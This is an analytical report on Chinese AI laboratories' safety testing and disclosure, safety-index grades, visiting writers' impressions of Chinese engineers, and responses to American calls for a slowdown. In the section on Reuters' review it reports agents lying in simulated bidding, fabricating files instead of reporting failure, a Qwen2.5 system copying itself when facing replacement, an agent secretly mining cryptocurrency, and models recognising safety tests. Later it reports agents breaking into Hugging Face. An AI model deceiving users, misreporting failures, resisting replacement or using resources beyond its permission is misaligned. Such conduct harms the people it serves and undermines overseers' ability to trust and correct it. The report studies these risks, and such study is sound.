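Nine releases (1.1%) had a result at or before launch. The other 22 results apparently came later, much as DeepSeek published its tests of R1 in *Nature* eight months after releasing the weights. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no qualifying result.

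### What SemiAnalysis counted

The researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a release if they found a figure or a substantive conclusion about that particular model, on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They didn't count general assurances, such as the statement in DeepSeek's public guide that it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them in tests. Arab 48 pointed out that such a statement is different from a published result that readers can link to a particular version.

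A release needed only one toxicity score to be counted, so some of the 31 may have had nothing on catastrophic risk. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Moonshot published hacking results for Kimi K3, Z.ai published them for GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek measured how willingly R1 answered harmful questions, but none of them covered all three areas. This finding is more worrying than the 3.6% figure because it concerns the most capable models and doesn't depend on how SemiAnalysis counted the small ones.

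### How much the 3.6% depends on the method

Chinese developers often publish a model in several sizes. SemiAnalysis treated each size as a separate release and did not apply a flagship's result to the smaller versions. A company that released ten sizes and tested only the largest would therefore score 10%.

The share could be much higher if it counted families of models instead of individual models. A rough estimate can start from the most generous assumption, that each of the 31 results belongs to a different family. If families average five models, there are about 171 families, and 18% have a result. If they average ten, the share is 36%. Families would need to average about 14 models for half to have a result. SemiAnalysis also included 116 research models alongside 741 meant for products, but leaving out the research models would raise the original share to 4.2% at most.

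Versions are worth counting separately because models that share a base model can pose different risks. R1 was far easier to jailbreak than V3, and GLM-5.3 was far better at exploiting software flaws than GLM-5.2, although each pair shares a base model. There is less reason to count a small copy of a tested flagship separately, since it will usually be less capable of dangerous tasks, although its refusals may be easier to get around.

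The method makes it hard to compare start-ups with large companies. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by percentage because companies name and count versions differently. Large companies also have many more products. Alibaba has registered 67 products and algorithms with the CAC, while DeepSeek has registered three, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. If both published one good safety report a year, Alibaba's percentage would probably be much lower.

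Reuters gave one total for the whole period, which could hide a recent improvement. The count starts in 2021, more than two years before any company published a frontier safety framework, so the early releases lower the average. It also ends before Moonshot reported in October 2026 how much it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and before DeepSeek promised in December 2026 that its model cards would state which risks it had evaluated. Moonshot and Z.ai were publishing hacking results by the summer of 2026, but two or three prominent releases don't establish a trend.

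SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Reuters noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but a fair comparison would also have to include every small version and research model since 2021. The American share would certainly be well below 100%, though probably still higher than the Chinese share, because the leading American companies routinely publish system cards with new flagship models.

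### Tests that nobody outside can see

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that when DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation did not mention dangerous-capability tests. A company may run such tests without publishing the results. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but he worried that a later model would be and that nobody would find out until people had downloaded it.

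Hashim wrote that DeepSeek did not appear to have tested the model but might have done so privately. Three months earlier, an unnamed source had said that DeepSeek ran such tests without announcing them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the chance that DeepSeek ran state-of-the-art tests at less than one in five. That estimate is a personal guess, but outsiders have little other evidence.

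Companies that don't publish safety test results can also hurt themselves. Hashim argued that their silence strengthens the case for American export controls on chips and gives American companies an excuse to cut corners. If DeepSeek did test V3.2, it could have answered both arguments with little effort by publishing the results.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, takes a broader approach, grading leading AI companies on safety twice a year from 4.3 (A+) to 0 (F). Its staff collect evidence from company documents, news reports, benchmarks and a survey. Independent experts grade the companies in six areas, and the institute averages their grades.

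The table compares overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions. The last two columns give July grades for "risk assessment", which covers testing and its disclosure, and "current harms", which includes performance on safety benchmarks.

| Company | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
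| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |

Z.ai and Alibaba did much better on current harms, where outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves, than on risk assessment. On current harms, they beat Meta and came close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which depends heavily on what a company publishes or tells the institute. Their low overall scores therefore partly reflect missing documents, though the documents may be missing because the companies never ran the tests.

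All three had done better on risk assessment in December, when Z.ai received a D+ and the others a D. The reviewers also lowered Anthropic and OpenAI from B to C+, so stricter marking may explain some of the fall. The institute used six indicators for this area in both editions, but the panel went from eight experts to seven.

The institute acknowledges the main objection, that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that merely says little. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful. The reviewers set their own weights for the indicators, so two of them can give different grades based on the same evidence.

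Some of the indicators also favour companies that take part in Western initiatives. One is whether a company reports to the G7, which China doesn't belong to, and another is whether it has signed a European code of practice. A company can also gain credit for answering the institute's survey, and Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to do so in 2026. Another indicator is support for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is a political position more than a safety practice.

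To reduce this bias, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. Chinese rules may even have helped the companies' ratings, which the institute said largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. The institute also criticised the companies for leaving existential safety to the government, though no company scored higher than a D+ on that subject in July.

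The index covers only a few Chinese developers. The July edition left out Moonshot and ByteDance, and its evidence ended on 3 June, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released. DeepSeek received an F for safety frameworks in July, when it had not published a framework. The release policy it published in December 2026 might raise that grade in the next edition.

### Why results go to the authorities

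Chinese companies already produce a lot of safety paperwork. To register a public chatbot, a company has to submit a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, ChinaTalk reported. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms and has to show that its model can handle sensitive questions. Companies test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 such questions, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by ChinaTalk. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had received more than 6,000 filings when this was reported.

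*Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI on the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, described China's requirements for testing consumer products before launch as stronger than any in the US. That is fair as a description of legal duties, but most of the tests concern content security, and a company that passes doesn't have to disclose the results to anyone besides its regulator.

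China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法) of 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public, as Colville explained. The US has no comprehensive federal rule that guarantees public disclosure either. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins anyway, and in OpenAI's case the victim, Hugging Face, had already made the attack public. Colville thinks disclosure by developers and by victims is less reliable in China, where public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping. Many Chinese laboratories also have no whistleblower policy, so an employee who wanted to report a danger would have little protection.

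Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, expects Beijing to become more secretive after a major AI incident rather than share what happened, based on its handling of COVID-19 (Trivium China Podcast, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). Developers elsewhere would then miss a warning about a fault that their own agents might have.

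Companies have less choice over how they disclose software flaws their models find. Z.ai, for example, now says it will use state vulnerability databases instead of its own public ledger. This limits the detail developers can give about their models' hacking ability, although they can still publish totals, as Moonshot did for K3.

None of these rules explains why a company wouldn't publish the share of jailbreaks that work on its model. DeepSeek published this figure in *Nature*, and nothing suggests that the authorities objected. The rules remove the pressure to publish more than they prevent publication, since a public report is extra work for a laboratory that sees safety as a matter of compliance.

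Chinese developers also have fewer chips. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that American export controls undermine safety by leaving laboratories less computing power for tests. The shortage is real, but people who want the controls lifted have an interest in making this argument. The shortage may explain why a company skips a test of agents that needs a lot of computing power, but not why it keeps finished results private.

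### What Reuters found about Chinese agents

Much of the public evidence comes from universities and others outside the developers. In early autumn 2026, Reuters examined more than 200 documents and identified at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their environment. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. The Straits Times carried the results in *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*.

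In an experiment published in March 2026, researchers from Chinese universities and the security company 360 had AI agents bid for simulated contracts. They told each agent what its product could do and what the customer needed. Agents using an Alibaba model or Moonshot's Kimi K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, compared with 84% for agents using a DeepSeek model. Agents using American models behaved similarly.

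When the researchers then let the agents learn from earlier rounds, deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. A 20-point rise from 84% or 88% would exceed 100%, so that figure must use another measure or a different starting point. Either way, the agents learned to lie more because lying helped them win. Chinese government guidance from May lists bidding as a possible use for agents, so such deception could become a practical problem fairly soon.

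The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested how 11 agents handled broken tools and missing files. Agents using both Chinese and American models guessed answers, swapped sources or fabricated files instead of reporting failure. The researchers distinguished this from hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact, because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

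Other cases come closer to loss of control. In March 2025, Fudan University researchers reported that a system using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had copied itself to another computing environment, without being instructed to replicate, after it encountered information that it would be replaced.

The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, without instructions to do so. Security systems detected and stopped it. This is probably the most useful of the cases, because the agent was not in an experiment designed to provoke bad behaviour. Outsiders would not have known about the incident if the developers had not reported it.

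Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit that studies advanced AI, told Reuters that these were the same warning signs American laboratories see "in less capable systems". Mallen did not consider them particularly dangerous yet. But several of the tests used models that were old by the time Reuters wrote about them, and results from Kimi K2 and Qwen2.5 can't show how K3 or the latest Qwen would behave.

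Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have begun to set up internal teams to evaluate safety, according to the news site El Balad's Arabic summary of the Reuters review.

### Whether outside testing is enough

Open weights make outside testing easier. Just Security, an online publication on law and national security, wrote that CAISI, an American centre, had issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

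CAISI also examines how closely models follow the Chinese Communist Party's views, so not all of its work concerns catastrophic risk. CAISI says its assessment of GLM-5.2 combined its own tests with results reported by Z.ai. Even a government tester may therefore have less evidence when a developer publishes little.

Chinese evaluators, including Concordia AI with its risk monitor, fill some of the gaps. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. But public testing can also become narrower. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI noted that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination.

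A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported that this is a growing problem with Chinese models, though Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest for recognising tests, at nearly 80%. Outside testers and developers both face this problem, but a developer can also look at what the model did on ordinary tasks during training. For example, only DeepSeek could have reported that its agents damaged a file system on its training platform.

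Outside testers often start late, too. In July the British AI Security Institute said it would test Kimi K3 as it does other open models, once Moonshot had released the weights, according to a statement quoted by Clark. It used Moonshot's hosted version to publish hacking results just before the weights came out. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, however, appeared only after people had downloaded that model's weights tens of thousands of times.

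## What researchers in the laboratories say, and why

Published safety tests show little about how the engineers who build Chinese models see the risks. In late April and early May 2026, a group of American and British AI writers had a rare chance to ask them. They spent nine days in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and met staff from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and several smaller developers. Kevin Xu, who described the trip in the newsletter Interconnected, estimated that the group had reached about 85% of the leading laboratories.

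Several of the visitors published accounts. They agree that the people they met seldom talked about the long-term dangers of AI, but they explain this differently.

### What the visitors heard

Most of the researchers Xu met were in their twenties, and few of them philosophised about what their work would do to society. When the visitors asked about safety, the researchers agreed that AI should not do bad things, but thought the government could and should prevent that. When asked for a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most mental work as well as people, several researchers at different companies said it was AI that could replace them. They didn't sound worried. Xu thought they were curious whether a machine could outdo its maker, and would happily move on to something else if it did.

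Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, asked researchers at Chinese labs about economic disruption, long-term social risks and how models ought to behave. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he wrote that they seemed to find these questions a "category error". Even those who spoke excellent English were simply confused, so language wasn't the obstacle. They thought their job was to build the best model. Lambert doesn't mention asking about biological weapons or cyberattacks, so his account isn't evidence that those subjects would have confused them too.

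Less than three months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Alex Colville reported in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that technicians at the company called AI safety research "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their models, because the company had too little computing power. One worried more about jobs than about existential risk.

But Colville also met engineers who were struggling to restrain their agents. One developer said the main challenge was to stop the company's agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and borrowed from METR, the American evaluation group. The CAC issued its opinions on the safe use of agents only after the trip, when the engineers had already been working on such problems for months.

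Researchers can easily take faults in current agents seriously while putting off concerns about superintelligence. Developers have to fix an agent that breaks into websites before customers will trust it, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to fix. Colville found this "deal-with-it-later pragmatism" at every laboratory the group visited.

Matt White, head of AI technology at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, gave a more favourable account of the same work in *Eight Days in China* (2026). He wrote that most major laboratories employ safety researchers and that their work is genuine. These researchers concentrate on content moderation, legal compliance and preventing misuse. Misuse includes some catastrophic risks, so a researcher who never mentions human extinction may still be working to reduce some of them.

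Outsiders see only some of this work. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reported that, by Concordia AI's count, five of China's ten leading AI companies published results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026.

### What the visitors could have missed

The hosts had reason to make a good impression. The Beijing News covered the trip and, according to Colville, quoted an unnamed source who called it a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Colville met only a few people at each company and couldn't tell whether they were typical. Some meetings were in conference rooms, where the formality discouraged sensitive questions. The meetings with Moonshot and Z.ai were much more relaxed, held over pizza or fried fish, which may be why Moonshot's staff were so frank about safety research.

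Xu's evidence is harder to weigh. Many of the conversations were private, so Xu combined them into composite observations and attributed none to a particular laboratory. A reader can't tell how many researchers wanted to leave safety to the government, or whether they worked at DeepSeek or Xiaomi.

The visitors also contradict each other about things that are easier to observe than private worries. White saw about six engineers at their desks on a holiday weekend and concluded that the extreme hours of Chinese AI workers are a myth, but Xu saw people working overtime during a national holiday and guessed that they slept on cots in the hallways. Lambert heard only respect between rival laboratories, while White heard about two teams at one company working on the same problem and refusing to share their results.

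In a comment on Interconnects, someone who claimed to work at one of the laboratories told Lambert that the tribalism was real, and that Lambert may not have seen it because people didn't want to show it to a visitor. Nobody can verify who wrote the comment, but if the staff could hide their rivalries from visitors, they could also have hidden their worries.

One exchange suggests that this sometimes happened. In a conference room, a well-respected Chinese policy expert said safety researchers were concerned because any ordinary person could now advance frontier models. Colville asked whether the expert was therefore worried about open source. After a brief pause, the expert said no and added that open source helps poorer countries develop, which is close to the official position. In private conversations, Colville gathered that people did see a problem with a model as powerful as Anthropic's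 Mythos falling into the wrong hands.

### Senior scientists who warn of catastrophe

Several of China's most eminent computer scientists have talked about catastrophic risk for years. In November 2023, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, joined an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety, Sixth Tone reported. That month, Lee Kai-Fu, the founder of 01.AI, proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers should work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, suggested setting aside 10% of capital for safety.

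Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory have said more about what they fear. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers all three, drawing mostly on Chinese speeches and articles.

Zhang Bo helped to set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978. In a 2022 speech, Zhang said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was rudimentary. Zhang meant that neural networks are hard to control or explain. Zhang has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", which here probably means having its own long-term goals, understanding its situation and being able to plan. In 2022 Zhang dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons, and thought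 deepfake fraud was a more serious danger. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products and so benefits commercially from warnings about insecure AI.

In 2015 Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a coming "superbrain" and admitted that it was not yet clear whether people would meet angels or devils. Six years later, Huang and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of AGI. They named three sources of risk: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". These correspond roughly to Western lists of AGI risks, though the essay describes the paper as confused in places. The researchers propose, for instance, to give AI values through simulated evolution, and in the next paragraph call this extremely difficult.

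In 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. By 2025 Huang preferred to speed up defences, and said that people should build a stronger shield rather than dull a spear for being too sharp. Huang has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen. The academy itself has produced little safety research.

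Zhou Bowen has done more to back statements about safety with resources. The yellow lines in the Chinese risk frameworks come from Zhou's "AI-45° Law", and the Shanghai laboratory supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in the country. Zhou now talks about making "safe AI" rather than making AI safe afterwards. The laboratory's main example is a model called SafeWork-R1, but its training doesn't obviously differ from that of other frontier models.

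Public statements by Chinese scientists may not reflect what they believe. Scientists have reason to avoid contradicting the Communist Party, and some may raise AI safety to be counted among the world's farsighted thinkers. But they made most of these remarks in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or at events in China, where few foreigners would hear them. Huang's 2015 article also came out long before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable.

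These scientists show that Chinese experts can fear catastrophe and say so publicly. Their statements are poor evidence of what model builders think, because nearly all of them speak as leaders of universities or state-backed institutes. Colville wondered how well senior academics such as Yao represent the companies developing the technology.

### Alarm in June

A few weeks after the group left, the American journalist Will Knight found much more concern at a June conference in Beijing. He then wrote an article for WIRED called "I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too". In a later WIRED podcast, he said that safety was a major theme of the conference and that people there shared Americans' fears of hackers misusing AI and systems running amok.

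The article's best-known line, that AI doesn't need a "Chernobyl moment", came from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, so it is evidence of American alarm voiced at a Chinese conference. *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (Semafor, 2026) correctly credited the words to an MIT scientist. The Polish account *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (Spider's Web, 2026) put the phrase in its headline and attributed the fear to researchers on both sides of the Pacific.

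Knight's description is calmer than the article's title. Some Chinese researchers worried that opaque, high-speed trading systems might cause a financial crash. At Fudan University in Shanghai, Knight visited a professor who studies how agents might copy themselves to other machines, look for resources and adapt to escape control. The models would do this "with a little bit of nudging". The professor wanted to work with American researchers to prevent such behavior.

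Knight's account differs from those of the earlier visitors partly because they met different people. Knight attended a conference with a safety theme, which attracts people who care about safety, while the earlier visitors toured model builders and mostly met people who were working to finish a model. This can't be the whole explanation, because Knight also visited laboratories and companies, where safety also came up a lot.

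The accounts agree more than their headlines suggest. Knight found that people in China were less interested than Americans in creating a "digital god" and more interested in making agents reliable enough to be useful. The engineers in Colville's account had the same priority. Many Chinese researchers are concerned about safety in the sense of keeping an agent from hacking a website, but far fewer seem concerned, at least in front of visitors, about the fate of humanity under superintelligence.

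### Young engineers

The simplest explanation is that the model builders are young engineers who have had little time or training to think about anything besides building models. Many core contributors are doctoral students interning for a year or two, with full access to the company's data and computing power. White put the average age at around 25 and heard that one laboratory had high-school students on its team. When Lambert pressed one researcher on the wider questions, the researcher cited the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China while lawyers run America.

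The person who claimed to work at one of the laboratories partly agreed. This person wrote on Interconnects that superintelligence needs people mature enough to take responsibility for it, but that in practice broader perspectives are often overwhelmed by "a pure engineering mindset and also by power". Another reader added that Chinese universities offer far less general education than American ones, so people leave social and ethical questions to experts in those fields.

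If this explanation is right, older researchers should say more about risk, and young engineers in American laboratories should be nearly as quiet about it as their Chinese counterparts. The senior scientists fit the first prediction, but they also have secure positions and public standing, so age may not be why they speak. The visitors compared the interns they met with American researchers in general, so they offer no evidence on the second prediction.

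The researchers must know the arguments about AI risk. White found that they read X, the main forum for American AI debates, every day. Afra Wang, a technology writer on the same trip, reported in *Mandate of AI* that people in China were poring over the 245-page system card for Mythos Preview, a model they couldn't use. A display in Z.ai's showroom permanently puts the company's progress towards AGI at 42%, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and people who make that joke have probably come across the idea of a dangerous machine. The researchers may find the arguments unconvincing or remote, or they may prefer not to discuss them.

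### Confucian roles, humility and harmony

Xu called the belief that it is researchers' job to build and the government's job to keep the public safe "quintessentially Confucian in some ways". In Confucian thought, people's duties depend on their place in society, and deciding the future of humanity is not a junior engineer's duty.

If the Confucian explanation were right, engineers would wait for the government to tell them how to make AI safe. But Colville found that engineers had begun working on agent safety months before the CAC issued its opinions on agents. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the senior scientists who speak out, unless Confucian roles let professors speak while engineers stay silent. Xu relies little on Confucianism, though, and in the same passage attributes the attitude to the political system the researchers live in.

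Lambert first attributed the scientists' reticence to "extreme humility", and wrote that they didn't want to comment on issues they were not informed about. On 7 May, Lambert corrected the article and explained in a note that humility could play a part, but that the system in which the scientists had grown up also shaped the habit. According to the revised text, this system doesn't encourage debate about how society should be organised and changed.

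The correction matters because, in conversation, a cautious researcher who may be keeping a strong opinion private can look like a humble one who has no firm opinion. Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, called Lambert's observation very accurate but rejected an explanation based on "Chinese engineering temperament" as culturally essentialist.

Liang Fang, who leads work on AI safety at Concordia AI, has offered another cultural explanation. According to Minval Politika, a Russian-language news site, Liang told The New York Times that Chinese culture emphasises the unity of heaven and humanity and regards everything, including AI, as part of nature. On this view, people see technology as a companion, and the Western story of a creature that turns on its maker feels foreign. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, by Kuo, draws the same contrast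 with Western visions of apocalypse.

Huang's question about angels and devils closely resembles that supposedly foreign story, and Zhang Bo has said outright that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Cultural explanations are also too easy to adapt. If Chinese engineers talked constantly about catastrophe, someone could attribute this to a Confucian sense of responsibility or a traditional concern for harmony. An ancient culture is a poor explanation for a recent change, such as the growth in Chinese safety research that Knight noticed over the year before the conference.

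### A future that belongs to the state

Wang's own explanation in *Mandate of AI* is that the state defines the future in China and companies are among its instruments, whereas in Silicon Valley the industry and its richest leaders define it. Wang describes an unwritten social contract under which Chinese companies build the technology, while the state and the academic institutions it funds deal with jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life. Government plans already describe how AI will spread through the economy, so an engineer with a different vision has nowhere to pursue it.

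If Wang is right, we would expect company staff to talk about technology and leave catastrophic risk to people at state-funded institutions. This is roughly what happens, since Huang and Zhou, who discuss such risks, lead state-backed laboratories, and Yao and Zhang Bo, who also do, are at Tsinghua. Wang's explanation fits the pattern of who speaks about catastrophic risk and who doesn't better than any other.

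Wang also understood the researchers' definition of AGI differently. Xu heard wonder in their wish to build an AI that could replace them, while Wang heard "the wisdom of what not to say". On Wang's reading, being replaced was a safe future for the researchers to describe to Westerners who might write everything down, and it fit the state's plans. Xu and Wang were on the same trip, and we can't tell from the researchers' words alone who was right.

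Wang's account has several problems. As Wang acknowledges, the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building AGI. Semafor reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI. These large ideas about the future come from companies, and Lee Kai-Fu's proposal on safety researchers also came from a company founder. The social contract may therefore constrain employees more than their employers, or it may allow ambition while discouraging public doubt.

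The account is also difficult to disprove, because a worried researcher who knows what not to say will be as silent about catastrophe as one who isn't worried. The Moonshot technician's comments to Colville are useful here because the technician raised fears for the job market, which was not an especially safe subject, and still thought existential risk mattered less. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines.

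### Few ways to object

Xu thinks ordinary Chinese researchers avoid social questions partly because they can do nothing about them. An American who fears AI can post on X, appear on podcasts or lobby lawmakers. Ordinary researchers in China have no similar ways to act, so Xu sees little reason for them to spend time on the subject.

China restricts criticism of technology. The New York Times reported that crashes involving self-driving cars attracted wide attention online before censors removed the posts. China also doesn't permit independent trade unions, which are among the loudest critics of AI in the West. Officials who promote AI as a source of economic growth may therefore be silencing pessimists.

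If researchers are quiet because they lack opportunities to speak, they would probably be franker in private or when they can write anonymously. The reply to Lambert is a small example, since its author complained about "power" in general terms on a foreign website. The policy expert who paused before answering Colville may be another.

Still, loss of control is a permitted subject in China. Xi Jinping has spoken about it, the government's AI Safety Governance Framework describes it in detail, and Huang suffered no obvious harm from signing a letter that called for a pause. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that intellectuals have considerable freedom to comment while the leadership hasn't settled its position. A researcher could have given the visitors a respectable answer about keeping AI under human control. Restrictions on dissent better explain why engineers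 don't organise or campaign than why they seemed to find the questions strange.

Lambert described a milder version of the same problem, saying that AI scientists in China have no established path to fame like America's most popular technology podcasts. One reader recommended the interviewer Zhang Xiaojun in reply, as a Chinese equivalent. Researchers who want a large audience may have more opportunities than Lambert realised, but an interviewer can't protect a guest who says the wrong thing.

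### Scarce computing power

Moonshot's technicians themselves said a company that can't afford enough chips to build a superintelligence has little need to study how one might escape. Chan (2026) applied this argument to the whole industry in *China is scared of AI*, writing that Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself but believe a runaway acceleration is still far off because their computing power is limited. A related argument, that Chinese models lag too far behind to show the worst risks, also appears in American debates about slowing AI development.

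If scarcity is the cause, researchers with more chips should worry more, but Colville found the same pragmatism at laboratories with significant computing resources. That is the best evidence against this explanation, though even the richest Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips than OpenAI. Xu recalled that one group of researchers' jaws literally dropped when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher.

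The laboratories also choose how to use the chips they have. Some told Xu that they devote 60% of their computing power to research, 20% to a model's initial training and 20% to its later training. They could use a small part of the research share for safety if they thought the subject important, and some safety research uses models small enough to run on a few chips.

The argument applies only to dangers that require a much stronger model. It doesn't cover hacking, since Moonshot's next major model completed a simulated attack on a company network.

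Z.ai's plans also suggest that a shortage of chips doesn't prevent interest in distant risks. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reported that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions. So far this is a promise to staff, and Z.ai may spend the money on self-improving AI before safety. But Tang evidently thought a Chinese company should prepare for dangers that Moonshot's technicians had dismissed two or three months earlier.

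### Weak rewards for safety work

Researchers may also neglect safety because it does little for their careers. Fu Jie, who was studying how to interpret advanced models at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research. He couldn't get enough money for it, especially from industry. He said many colleagues relied on "self-motivation", and that people needed to know the work wouldn't hold their careers back. Concordia AI found at the time that the Chinese state had yet to make a major investment in safety research.

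Incentives inside the companies also favor work on ability over work on safety. White found that engineers cared about the work itself and about their models' places on public leaderboards, which mostly rank ability. An intern can show within weeks that they improved a model's coding score, but preventing an accident produces no leaderboard result. Colville noticed that competition was also pushing companies to sell agents as quickly as possible, which leaves less time for tests.

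If this explanation is right, safety research should grow once companies and governments pay for it, and there are signs that it has grown. White met safety researchers at most major laboratories, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a large safety team, and Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have started internal groups to evaluate safety. Fu's complaint is almost three years old and comes from one academic in Hong Kong, so it may no longer describe the mainland companies well.

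Career incentives explain what people work on better than what they believe. Engineers who earn nothing from safety research can still have opinions about it, and many American engineers do. The incentives could shape opinions indirectly, since people who never work on a problem seldom learn to recognize it. But that doesn't explain why safety became a career in California sooner than in Beijing. One answer, following Wang's argument, is that American companies created many of those jobs when they decided that humanity's fate was their responsibility.

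### Which Americans

All the visitors compared Chinese researchers with American ones, usually without saying which Americans they meant. Xu had in mind people who discuss the future of humanity on X and podcasts or lobby politicians. They are the easiest to notice but may not be typical. A 25-year-old Google engineer who has to meet a delegation of Chinese journalists would be a fairer comparison, and might also talk only about the technology.

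American opinion is also divided, so the contrast between worried Americans and unworried Chinese exaggerates how much Americans agree. Mint reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over self-improving AI. Chan describes the leading American companies as intensely focused on building it. WIRED's Knight said that the Trump administration had treated AI safety as an obstacle to growth, while people in China tended to think that a reliable agent would sell better. In early 2024 Sixth Tone noted that present-day problems such as discrimination, privacy and jobs dominated discussion of AI risks in the US and Europe too.

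Surveys of the general public can't show what researchers think, because an engineer who has watched an agent hack a website has different evidence from someone who uses a chatbot for shopping. The New York Times reported that in a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Bai Guo, a professor at a business school in Shanghai, thought Chinese consumers were optimistic because they already found AI useful in daily life.

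A useful survey would anonymously ask similar staff at, say, Moonshot and OpenAI the same questions, with separate ones about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. It could also help show why Chinese engineers express little worry. If they are hiding their fears, they should report more worry anonymously than they did to the visitors. If their training has led them to ignore these risks, their answers should be much the same in both settings. If a shortage of chips is the reason, worry should increase with the size of a laboratory's computing budget.

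## Chinese responses to American calls for a slowdown

The engineers who met foreign visitors in the spring of 2026 seldom mentioned catastrophic risk. In September, the heads of three rival American companies publicly raised the issue and called for slower AI development. Chinese officials, newspapers and executives responded. Most of them discussed American motives, and few of the official replies denied the dangers.

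### What the American executives asked for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the dispute on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. His first reason was that since about the summer, AI had sped up its own development by helping to build the next models, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

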